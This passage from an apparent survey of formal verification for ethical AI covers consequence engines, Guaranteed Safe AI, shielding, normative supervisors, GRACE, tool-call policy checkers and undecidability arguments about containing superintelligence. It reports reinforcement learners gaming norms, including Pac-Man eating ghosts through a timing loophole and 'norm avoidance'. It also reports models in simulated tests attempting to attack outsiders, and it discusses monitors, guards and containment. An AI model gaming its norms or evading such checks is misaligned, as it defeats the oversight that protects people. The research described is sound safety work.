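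The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In its results, h1 never falls and h2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. The table compares these results with the physical trials.

| | 33 physical runs | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans stay out of the hole | 9% | 28% |
| Exactly one falls in | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall in | 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot can get anywhere in one step. The humans also differ, since the physical ones drove steadily at the hole. The grid removed the fault that caused the worst physical results, because a robot that completes a rescue in one step cannot change its decision halfway. The grid also created a new fault, the move to the far corner. That move harms nobody when the robot makes it, and the engine looks only one action ahead,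 so it cannot detect that the move will leave the robot with no good actions.

A further check left out the grid. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 in total. In all of them, the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when every other action was predicted to do the same. This result does not depend on any model of the world, so it would also hold for an engine whose simulator made its predictions at random.

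### From beliefs to people

The property about h1 describes only the robot's beliefs, in both its condition and its conclusion, so a robot that could not detect a person in a hole would satisfy it automatically. As with the robot that searches rubble for survivors, to draw a conclusion about people we must also assume that the robot's beliefs are accurate. On the grid they were accurate because the simulated environment gave the robot correct information, but a robot that relied on its own cameras would sometimes miss someone.

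The engine also evaluates only outcomes that its designers have listed, so checking all 65,536 combinations of them does not cover an outcome missing from the list. Winfield and colleagues programmed the simulated world in advance, so their robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. If someone had dug a second hole, the engine would have scored every action as equally safe for a person walking towards that hole, and the robot would have continued to its goal.

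Other agents are even harder to model. Like the later Asimov robot, the e-puck relied on a simulator in which "humans" move in straight lines, and it corrected the resulting errors by rerunning the simulation every half second. The rescue also depended on the "human" swerving away from the robot, but a real person might stop, step over it or swerve into the hole.

AJPF and PRISM represent a person's uncertain behaviour differently. AJPF explores what happens if she moves and what happens if she stays, without considering how likely each is, so its results hold whatever the odds. PRISM's figure for h2 holds only if each is 50% likely. Its figure for h1 is more robust, because a probability of zero here means that no run of the model takes her into the hole. Neither tool covers a person who does something the model does not allow, such as running.

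### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees in earlier sections are absolute, so they cover every run. A probabilistic guarantee means only that the specification holds with at least a given probability. The 58% from the physical trials is an observed frequency in 33 runs, not a guarantee of either kind. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73%. PRISM's figures are exact, but they apply to the grid rather than the physical trials.

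To carry a result from a model to the world, a verifier needs a limit on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple version. Suppose an agent provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then, in the real world,

    P(the agent meets the specification for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

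The bound shrinks quickly. A robot that decides every half second takes 100 steps in 50 seconds and 7,200 in an hour. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 50 seconds and less than 0.1% for an hour. To guarantee 99% for an hour, ε would have to be about 1.4 in a million. These figures may be too pessimistic, because many model errors hurt nobody. But they would be too optimistic if someone looked for situations the model gets wrong, because errors could then be more frequent than ε allows.

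Using the formula also requires knowing ε. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that any such number rests on an assumption. An agent's model of its environment is always approximate, partly because its observations and computing power are limited. The agent also has to start with prior probabilities, which express how likely different environments are before it has any evidence, and Hibbard considers the choice of these arbitrary.

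For example, suppose engineers have watched 20 people meet a rescue robot, and all 20 swerved away. Two verifiers then estimate the chance that the next person won't swerve. One starts by treating every possible rate of swerving as equally likely and gets 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The other starts with a 50% chance that people always swerve, spreads the remaining 50% evenly over all possible rates, and gets 1 in 484, or 0.2%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same observations. A proof could use either number, but the smaller one would give a stronger guarantee.

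Hibbard adds that the laws of physics are not settled, so nobody can be certain even of an agent's internal states, which depend on physical hardware. He recommends estimating the risk of failure and reducing it. For instance, designers could keep an agent from acting until the estimated error in its environment model is small enough.

This objection is sound against anyone who claims an unconditional proof about the world, but weaker against a proof that lists the prior among its assumptions. Hibbard's alternative has the same difficulty, because an estimate of risk also needs a prior. In practice, verifiers can use the most pessimistic prior that anyone seriously defends and collect more data. After 2,000 people had swerved, even the more cautious verifier's figure would be 0.05%. This approach works for common events in stable conditions, but much less well for rare disasters or for people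 who behave differently once they know how the robot works.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model, and want to make the model an explicit part of the system. They call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach has a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the model. As in the theorem about mediated actions, the AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

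Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Near the bottom is a simulator that engineers have trained but cannot inspect. Higher up are cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, then models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. The check of the consequence engine without the grid comes close to this last case and shows its drawback. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can prove only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens to people.

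The main technique for coping with an imperfect model is overapproximation, which means allowing for more than could really happen. If a person can walk no faster than 1.5 metres a second, then in two seconds she will be within 3 metres of where she is now. A verifier who uses this fact doesn't need to predict which way she will go. If the hole is 4 metres away, she will not fall into it in the next two seconds, provided she doesn't run. But the robot must then treat everyone within 3 metres of a hole as being in danger, and in a crowd it might find no action that it could prove safe.

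Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way. The model would contain a set of things each person might do, and the verifier would have to check that the specification holds for all of them.

### The critics and the replies

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, responds to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, singling out Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while engineers have only rough models of the physical world. He argues that they can therefore get estimates at most, whereas advocates of the approach mostly hope to guarantee that complex AI systems never fail. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the 2024 paper, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it concedes much of Dickson's point, because a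 limit on the probability of harm is a weaker promise than "guaranteed" suggests.

The sharpest disagreement is about a proposal to use proofs to stop DNA synthesis machines from making dangerous sequences. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a whole human body. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

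Ammann replies that a verifier would only need to compare every protein that a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and would not have to predict the course of an illness. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect a human. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. The approach greatly simplifies the problem, but it requires a complete list of the proteins and a reliable model of how each pair interacts, and Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists have neither. The test also covers only infection of humans, so a virus that destroyed crops would pass it.

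Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests instead in the discussion of Ammann's post that a biosafety board draw up a list of safe sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the machine can make nothing else. This is much more feasible because the proof would be about a list rather than about harm. It would still rely on the board to judge correctly which sequences are safe.

Advocates also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. The first argument is persuasive. The second is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might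 try. People also might not be able to understand or audit the AI's model.

Ammann also describes safeguards for when the model is wrong. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Another design allows the more capable controller to act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. On the five-by-five grid, such a check could have rejected the move to the far corner if the designers had counted as safe only positions from which the robot could still reach both humans.

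In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying that it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. A conditional guarantee leaves its conditions unproved, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. But a monitor cannot prevent harm when that harm is the first sign of an error.

According to Ammann, the approach suits problems that scientists already understand well, such as running an electricity grid or a supply chain. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots. Most of the ethical principles in this literature are about particular individuals, such as a patient who refuses her medicine or a person walking towards a hole. A care robot's designers could still use overapproximation to prove that it will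 not hit anyone too hard, but proving that it will not frighten anyone would be much harder.

### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme. Its aims in the original 2024 thesis were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

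The programme cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

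Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 states that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. It has one funding track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that try to break them. The tools are still meant to handle physical systems, uncertainty and neural networks eventually.

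ARIA says it made the change because of urgency and the pace of AI progress, and does not say that world models proved too hard. Still, software is the easiest place to make a model match the thing it describes, because people define exactly what each instruction in a programming language does. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A proof about a firewall can cover every message it might receive, whereas nobody can write a proof that covers every person who might walk towards a hole.

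In the new thesis, Ammann also expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. People must then carefully examine the specification and the assumptions around it. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation will also need a good reason to believe that it is about the system they are actually using, and Ammann lists this as an open problem.

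## Can the guarantee survive learning and neural networks?

The verified agents described so far follow decision rules that people wrote. Most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. No line in such a network corresponds to "tell x only if x is authorised", so a verifier can't examine it the way it examines a BDI program. Researchers have tried three other ways to use explicit principles: filtering the network's actions with an outside checker, using the principles to influence its training, and having the system learn rules in a form that people and verifiers can read.

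### Shielding a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The policy assigns an action to each state the agent can be in. Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), puts a filter between this policy and the actuators.

Engineers first write a safety property in temporal logic and build a finite model of everything the surroundings might do in response to each action. An algorithm then finds the states in which the agent can stay safe indefinitely:

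    W₀   = all states that break no rule
    Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where some action leads only to states in Wᵢ

It repeats the second line until no more states drop out, leaving a set W. In each state in W, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in W. Each state has at least one such action, since a state without one would have dropped out.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot must never roll into the crossing at the bottom of a ramp, and the ramp is too steep for it to brake. Being on the ramp breaks no rule, so the ramp is in W₀. But every action there leads to the crossing, so the ramp is removed in the next round, and the shield blocks the step onto it. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow that step and then have no safe action left. The rescue robot on the five-by-five grid made the same kind of mistake when it moved to a corner from which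 it could not help.

If the agent starts in W and can act only through the shield, it never breaks the rule in the model. As in the theorem about mediated actions, the proof holds for any policy, so retraining the network does not invalidate it. But the finite model has to include everything the environment can do. The proof covers only the rule, so a shielded robot with a badly trained policy might never deliver anything.

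### A theorem prover in a Pac-Man game

A shield is normally computed before the agent starts work, so its rules are awkward to change later. Duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty, as in Chisholm's puzzle, are also hard to handle in temporal logic. For these reasons, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) introduces a "normative supervisor" that uses a theorem prover for deontic logic to reason afresh at every step.

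They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Ghosts normally kill Pac-Man on contact, but after he eats a power pellet they become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added one norm, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Each move then goes through these steps:

1. The supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves.
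2. It adds rules that connect moves to the norm. If a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it, so the ban on eating ghosts becomes a ban on moving north.
3. The theorem prover, SPINdle, derives which moves are forbidden.
4. The learned policy chooses from the remaining moves.
5. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each one a score, the number of rules that would still apply minus the number it would defeat. It passes on the moves with the highest score and records the situation.

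With Q(s, a) for the total reward that the policy expects after taking move a in state s, the agent's choice is

    a = the move in permitted(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

The supervisor determines permitted(s), and training determines Q. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the procedure in steps 3 and 4 returns either moves that break no norm or no moves. They also proved that it can return no moves only when scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner, or when one blocks the only way out of a dead end.

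They trained the policy on 250 games and ran 1,000 test games under each set of norms.

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Must not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Must also avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Must also avoid the areas around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0 / 0 |

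The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell because ghosts no longer earned him points. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions. Pac-Man still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games because the supervisor looks only one move ahead and lets him walk into corridors where he can be trapped.

Banning power pellets removed the problem, because ghosts then never become scared. It also ruined Pac-Man's play, although he doesn't need power pellets to win. The learned policy has no information about the ban. When the supervisor blocks the policy's highest-ranked move, the next best may be to stand still, and Pac-Man can then stay there until a ghost eats him. The proof about the supervisor still holds in these games, but it covers only permitted(s), and how well Pac-Man plays depends on Q.

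### What the filter can't see

A filter can also miss a violation that its rules don't cover. While examining the logs, Neufeld and colleagues found that Pac-Man could eat a ghost without breaking any encoded norm. If he and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared after he moves but before determining which of them gets eaten. The supervisor checked the move before the ghost became scared, so it correctly found that no norm prohibited the move.

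Adding an exception produced a more worrying result. Under a new norm, Pac-Man had to avoid ghosts until he ate one, after which he could eat as many as he liked. He broke the original ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. The researchers explain that the extra rewards after a first violation had affected the learner, so it more often ended up in places where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. The supervisor still never approved a forbidden move when a permitted one was available.

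In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms, for example by bringing about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. The thesis proposes a definition of the problem and ways to reduce it as part of a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO. In this pipeline, advisors representing people such as the user, the manufacturer and the police argue about which norms apply in a situation. The pipeline uses their arguments to supervise a reinforcement learner, and another algorithm extracts such arguments from data so that engineers don't have to write them all by hand. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

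Engineers can avoid some of these problems by letting the filter add actions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. The system uses SLEEC rules, which lawyers and ethicists can write in near-English. Under one rule, the robot refuses food outside mealtimes and explains why, but if the patient's glucose is low, it must offer an approved snack and inform the nurse. A monitor translates sensor readings into the rules' conditions, and an executable formal model works out the resulting obligations. Another component sends these to the robot's control system, where they override its other plans. The robot itself may use learning or any other method.

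De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly assigned conditions, and the system produced the expected obligation in all of them, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds. Their conclusion that the system effectively ensures adherence to ethical principles goes further than the test, because the expected obligations came from the same nine rules the system was enforcing, and the experiment simulated both the robot's perception and its actions. The results are good evidence only that the program applies its rules correctly. Sensors could still misread a patient's glucose. A separate demonstration on a humanoid robot covered only one rule, without its time limits. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics who had published on SLEEC rules.

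### Putting principles into the reward

A policy trained without the norms may keep trying to do what the filter forbids. An alternative is to train it on the norms from the start. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, write the condition for violating each norm in temporal logic, for example ◊(Pac-Man eats a ghost). A program turns this formula into a small automaton that follows the game and registers each violation. The learner's reward at each step is then

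    new reward = game reward − the penalties for any norms violated at this step

The method penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance because a learner that earns points for compliance may prolong the game to collect more of them. An automatic search chooses the size of the penalties. If they are too small, the agent ignores the norm, and if they are too large, it may neglect everything else. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that will never leave a perfectly safe garage if avoiding collisions is its absolute priority.

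Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, each produced 20 policies, and each policy played 10,000 games. Without penalties, Pac-Man ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With penalties, he ate 0.0089 under DQN and 0.0048 under PPO, and only 0.0009 when the policies learned from images of the screen. These rates are lower than the supervisor's 0.043 in the earlier experiments, even though only the supervisor came with a proof. The comparison is rough because the mazes and learning methods differ, but the result is plausible, since penalties during training discourage a policy from entering corridors where Pac-Man might be trapped.

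The PPO policies still ate about 960 ghosts in 200,000 games, and nothing in the training excludes a policy that eats many more. The researchers also tried two conflicting norms, one banning ghost-eating and a more important one requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. With the same norms and penalties, PPO broke the more important norm in about 4% of games and DQN in more than 40%. Although the formulas have an exact meaning, the agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. The approach also relies on correct labels for each state. The game supplies these in Pac-Man, but a care robot would need another program to recognise when a patient is distressed.

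### Constitutions and the Model Spec

Developers of large language models also use explicit principles in training, but they write them in ordinary language. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, Bai and colleagues gave a model a "constitution", a list of principles such as choosing the less harmful response. In the first stage, the model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a principle and revised it, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers by the principles, and its preferences became the reward for reinforcement learning.

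OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The spec contains rules that users and developers can't override and defaults that they can adjust.

A verifier needs a specification that takes a situation and returns the permitted actions, as the rankings for the Asimov robot do. The Model Spec does not do this, despite its name, and nobody has such a function for a principle like choosing the less harmful response. Even if someone wrote one, training would only make the model more likely to follow it. The document influences the examples and rewards used in training, which influence the network's weights, which produce the behaviour, but no known theorem connects the document to the behaviour. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call Constitutional AI promising but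 object that it relies on opaque neural reasoning and has no transparent way to justify a decision.

Without a proof, evidence that a model follows its principles has to come from tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, for example, models attempted to attack outsiders at rates ranging from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models. Such a test covers one kind of misconduct, so it doesn't measure how well a model follows its developer's document as a whole. Even a low failure rate may be too high for some rules. One failure in 100 runs might be acceptable when a model formats a spreadsheet, but a hospital would probably not accept that rate for the rule about a patient's records.

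### Learning a principle from cases

A learned rule is much easier to verify if people can read it. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson demonstrated this in *Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent* (2007). Their program dealt with cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker can either accept the decision or try to change the patient's mind. People described each case by how far each option satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harm, benefit the patient and respect the patient's autonomy.

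The dilemma allowed 18 cases, and the Andersons gave the program the right answer in four of them. The program used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It found a principle that can be put into words: the health worker should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. In the other 14 cases, this principle gave the answer that ethicists agreed on.

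The learning doesn't have to be reliable here, because people can read the learned principle and a verifier can run it on all 18 cases. But as with the program in *Formal Raising*, a correct principle gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong, and its inputs are scores that people supply for each duty.

With more actions to compare, a learned rule can have faults that are harder to see. In the Andersons' later program, GenEth, a principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for the difference between two actions on every duty. Suppose a care robot has learned to prefer action a to action b if either clause holds:

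    benefit(a) − benefit(b) ≥ 1     and   autonomy(a) − autonomy(b) ≥ −1
    benefit(a) − benefit(b) ≥ −2    and   autonomy(a) − autonomy(b) ≥ 2

The first clause ranks an action higher if it brings some benefit for a small loss of autonomy, and the second does so if it brings a large gain in autonomy for some loss of benefit. Both seem reasonable. Suppose a patient refuses her medicine, and the robot can accept this (benefit −1, autonomy 1), remind her again (benefit 0, autonomy 0) or notify her doctor (benefit 1, autonomy −1). By the first clause, reminding is better than accepting, and notifying is better than reminding. By the second, accepting is better than notifying. These preferences form a cycle, so the robot has no best action.

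If each score runs from −2 to 2, there are only 25 possible actions, and a program can check every set of three in well under a second. If it finds a circle, the designers could add a case that breaks it and run the learning program again. No comparable check exists for a preference hidden in a neural network.

### GRACE: a learned agent inside a reasoned one

Jahn and colleagues want to combine readable rules that grow with experience and a learned agent of almost any design. They criticise systems such as the normative supervisor for needing a complete set of rules in advance. Their architecture, GRACE, separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals:

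    permitted = MoralModule(observation)
    proposed  = DecisionModule(permitted, observation)
    action    = Guard(proposed, permitted, observation)

The moral module must use explicit, formal reasoning. It returns broad types of conduct, such as "protect this information", because moral rules are rarely about individual words or keystrokes. The decision module, which can be a neural network, chooses a specific action. The guard then blocks that action unless it belongs to a permitted type.

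The moral module's rules connect reasons to types of conduct, and some rules have priority over others. In a hypothetical example, an AI therapy assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park and intend to hurt themselves. The location is private data, so the assistant protects it and does nothing.

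A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee, objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The module adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and gives it priority over the privacy rule that produced the mistake. People can read the new rule and the reason for it, and test its effect on other cases before they put the assistant back into use.

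In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, so the patient's wish conflicts with the duty to report. The module has no priority between them because the wish played no part in the earlier mistake. It therefore permits both, and the decision module chooses between them. In the paper's example, the decision module chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

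This example shows that a guarantee of permissible conduct can mean little. If the decision module had chosen to respect the wish, every component would still have worked as designed, and a proof that the assistant takes only permitted actions would still hold. The one component that nobody can verify makes the most serious decision. Jahn and colleagues present this as an advantage because a neural network can estimate how real the danger is, which is a fair point. But a designer who wanted a guarantee would have to look for unresolved conflicts between rules in advance and decide which rule takes priority.

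Another difficulty is that the guard may be able to determine only with some probability whether a reply "protects privacy", though it can easily check whether a phone number belongs to an emergency service. Jahn and colleagues say that hard guarantees for the decision module are difficult or impossible, and that what the guard can guarantee will depend on the application.

GRACE is so far a plan for obtaining guarantees. It has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. A full implementation is under development and will be evaluated later. The researchers have not yet settled on a temporal logic for types of conduct. Nor have they generated the guard automatically from formulas in that logic, which would connect GRACE to shielding.

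### Turning written policies into checks on tool calls

Many companies now want language-model agents to follow the rules already written for their staff and software. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things like send a payment or change a booking. A checker can inspect each call before it runs, and *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into such checks. Its example policies include sending money only to known counterparties, leaving basic-economy bookings unchanged, and getting the user's explicit confirmation before any destructive action.

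Formal checks can eliminate violations of the formal rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into first-order logic and restricts what the model can generate. It reached 100% conformance and no harmful actions on several benchmarks. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. A plan passes only if

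- every tool call meets that tool's conditions of use;
- the plan can't get stuck partway;
- every possible run of the plan obeys the policy.

The verifier goes through the plan and tracks what must be true at each step. In one example, the plan uses one tool to look up a reservation and another to calculate a difference in hours, then applies the rules. When the verifier reaches the rules, it can rely only on what the two tools' specifications guarantee about their results. Checking the whole plan is a real advance on checking calls one at a time, because a filter that sees only the next call may let an agent cancel a customer's old booking and then block the new one. But if a tool doesn't meet its specification, the proof no longer applies to what happens.

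Someone also has to turn the written policy into formal rules, and language models now do much of this work. *ActPlane* (2026) had a coding agent translate 607 policies into rules for an operating system to enforce. The job took 34 minutes and cost about 3 cents per policy, compared with roughly $11 for a software engineer. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026), one model writes rules in the policy language Cedar and another criticises them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written text than earlier hand-coded rules.

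These translations can be wrong in ways that enforcement doesn't reveal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three errors: the model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. An agent can still score 100% conformance with any of these errors, because the score measures obedience to the translated rules. For example, if the translation of "refund to the original card unless it has expired" omits the exception, the agent will send refunds to expired cards and still conform perfectly.

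Error rates for the translation therefore matter as much as error rates for the agent, and they are harder to measure because someone has to compare each rule with the text. In the *ActPlane* experiment, two language-model agents cross-checked all 607 translations, and people reviewed 100 chosen at random. Random review is a sound method, but it can miss errors. If 12 of the 607 translations were wrong, a careful review of 100 would miss all 12 about 11% of the time. Even if each translation had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 607 were right would be about 0.2%.

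Proof can cover part of this gap. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a checking program in the proof language Lean and a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. This protects against mistakes in the program but not in the specification, because the written policy has no formal meaning to compare the specification with. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly describes its rules as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete. It recommends testing the rules with scenarios written by independent authors, and deliberately altering rules to check whether the tests detect the change.

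Some conditions can't be translated into a formal language. *Sapien* (2026) has a formal language for the permitted sequences of tool calls, so a rule can require, for instance, that an agent reply only to the address that wrote to it. When a condition depends on understanding language, the rule's writer can state it in plain words and a separate language model judges whether it is met. There is probably no better way at present to enforce a rule against sending threatening emails. A proof could then cover the order of the calls, but a neural network would still decide whether an email is threatening.

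## Do undecidability and self-modification rule such proofs out?

Every proof described so far concerns one program, one check or one model. A general procedure that could read any agent's code and determine whether the agent will ever break a given rule would be more useful, but Rice's theorem (1953) shows that none can exist. Some researchers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee how an intelligent machine will behave. Löb's theorem (1955) also makes it hard for an agent that rewrites itself to prove that its new version will obey.

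### Why no procedure works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If an algorithm A could do this, a programmer could write a program that reads another program's code, uses A to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. Given its own code, this new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

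The same result limits what anyone can find out about a care robot. Take any program B and input y, and write a new program for the robot:

    run B on y, with no access to the loudspeaker
    tell(visitor)

This robot reads out the patient's records if B stops, and never does if B runs forever. So a procedure that could decide for every program whether it ever discloses the records could also decide whether B stops. No algorithm can do that for every B and y, so no such procedure exists.

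Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program contains the instruction "tell", and a program without that instruction, or any other route to the loudspeaker, will never tell anyone anything.

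Rice's theorem also allows a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know". A verifier that approves a program only when it has found a proof can be right about every program it approves, but it can't approve every safe program.

### The engineer at the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turned the halting problem into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past, who may have reformed, has written the software for an automatic railway switch. A robot has arrested her and should keep her in custody if her software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code, the scenario involves no randomness, and one of the two choices is clearly right. Yet no program can make the right choice for every piece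 of software she might have written.

The engineer then promises that her software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. This excludes infinite loops, but the robot's problem remains undecidable. Suppose that on an input of length n, the software simulates the first n steps of B on y, and sends the train the wrong way if B has stopped by then. Every run finishes within the promised time, but some input is dangerous if and only if B eventually stops on y, so deciding whether the software is safe would again solve the halting problem.

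The difficulty here is that the inputs can be any length. If the switch accepted at most 1,000 bits, there would be finitely many runs, so the question would be decidable, although 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs are too many to try one by one.

Englert and colleagues require the robot to release the engineer if her software is safe and hold her if it isn't. A robot that released her only after finding a proof that the software was safe would never free a saboteur, but it would hold some innocent engineers forever. Detaining an innocent person is a serious wrong, but rejecting a safe action matters much less if the robot has an acceptable fallback.

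Despite undecidability, Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Searching for a proof may go on forever, but checking a finished one always ends, and an honest engineer usually has some idea why her program is safe. They also admit that undecidable cases might be rare in practice, though "most programs" is hard to define because the definition depends on how programs are encoded as text.

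They also worry that governments will use the theorem to excuse crimes by autonomous weapons as provably unavoidable errors. This would be a bad excuse, since undecidability doesn't force anyone to deploy a weapon without a proof that it obeys its ethical principles.

### Does this make superintelligence uncontrollable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. Its central program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(), which harms people. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm humans.

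To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that these restrictions would be useless for a machine that is meant to help with epidemics and climate change and takes the state of the world as its input.

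*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that designers need to understand only the particular program they are building, not to have a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. They can also write that program to be easier to understand. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response adds that engineers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines.

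This reply is correct about the logic, and it may even concede too much. An agent can run arbitrary programs safely if they can't act. For example, one line of code can guard HarmHumans() by refusing every call to it. Predicting a violation is undecidable here, but the guard prevents one however long T runs, without having to predict whether T will stop.

The guard works because the harmful operation is labeled. Real actions have no such labels, so a guard against harm in general needs a reliable world model. The reply therefore shows that undecidability does not rule out such a guard, but it does not show that anyone can build one. CSER similarly concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in principle.

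### What a verifiable design costs

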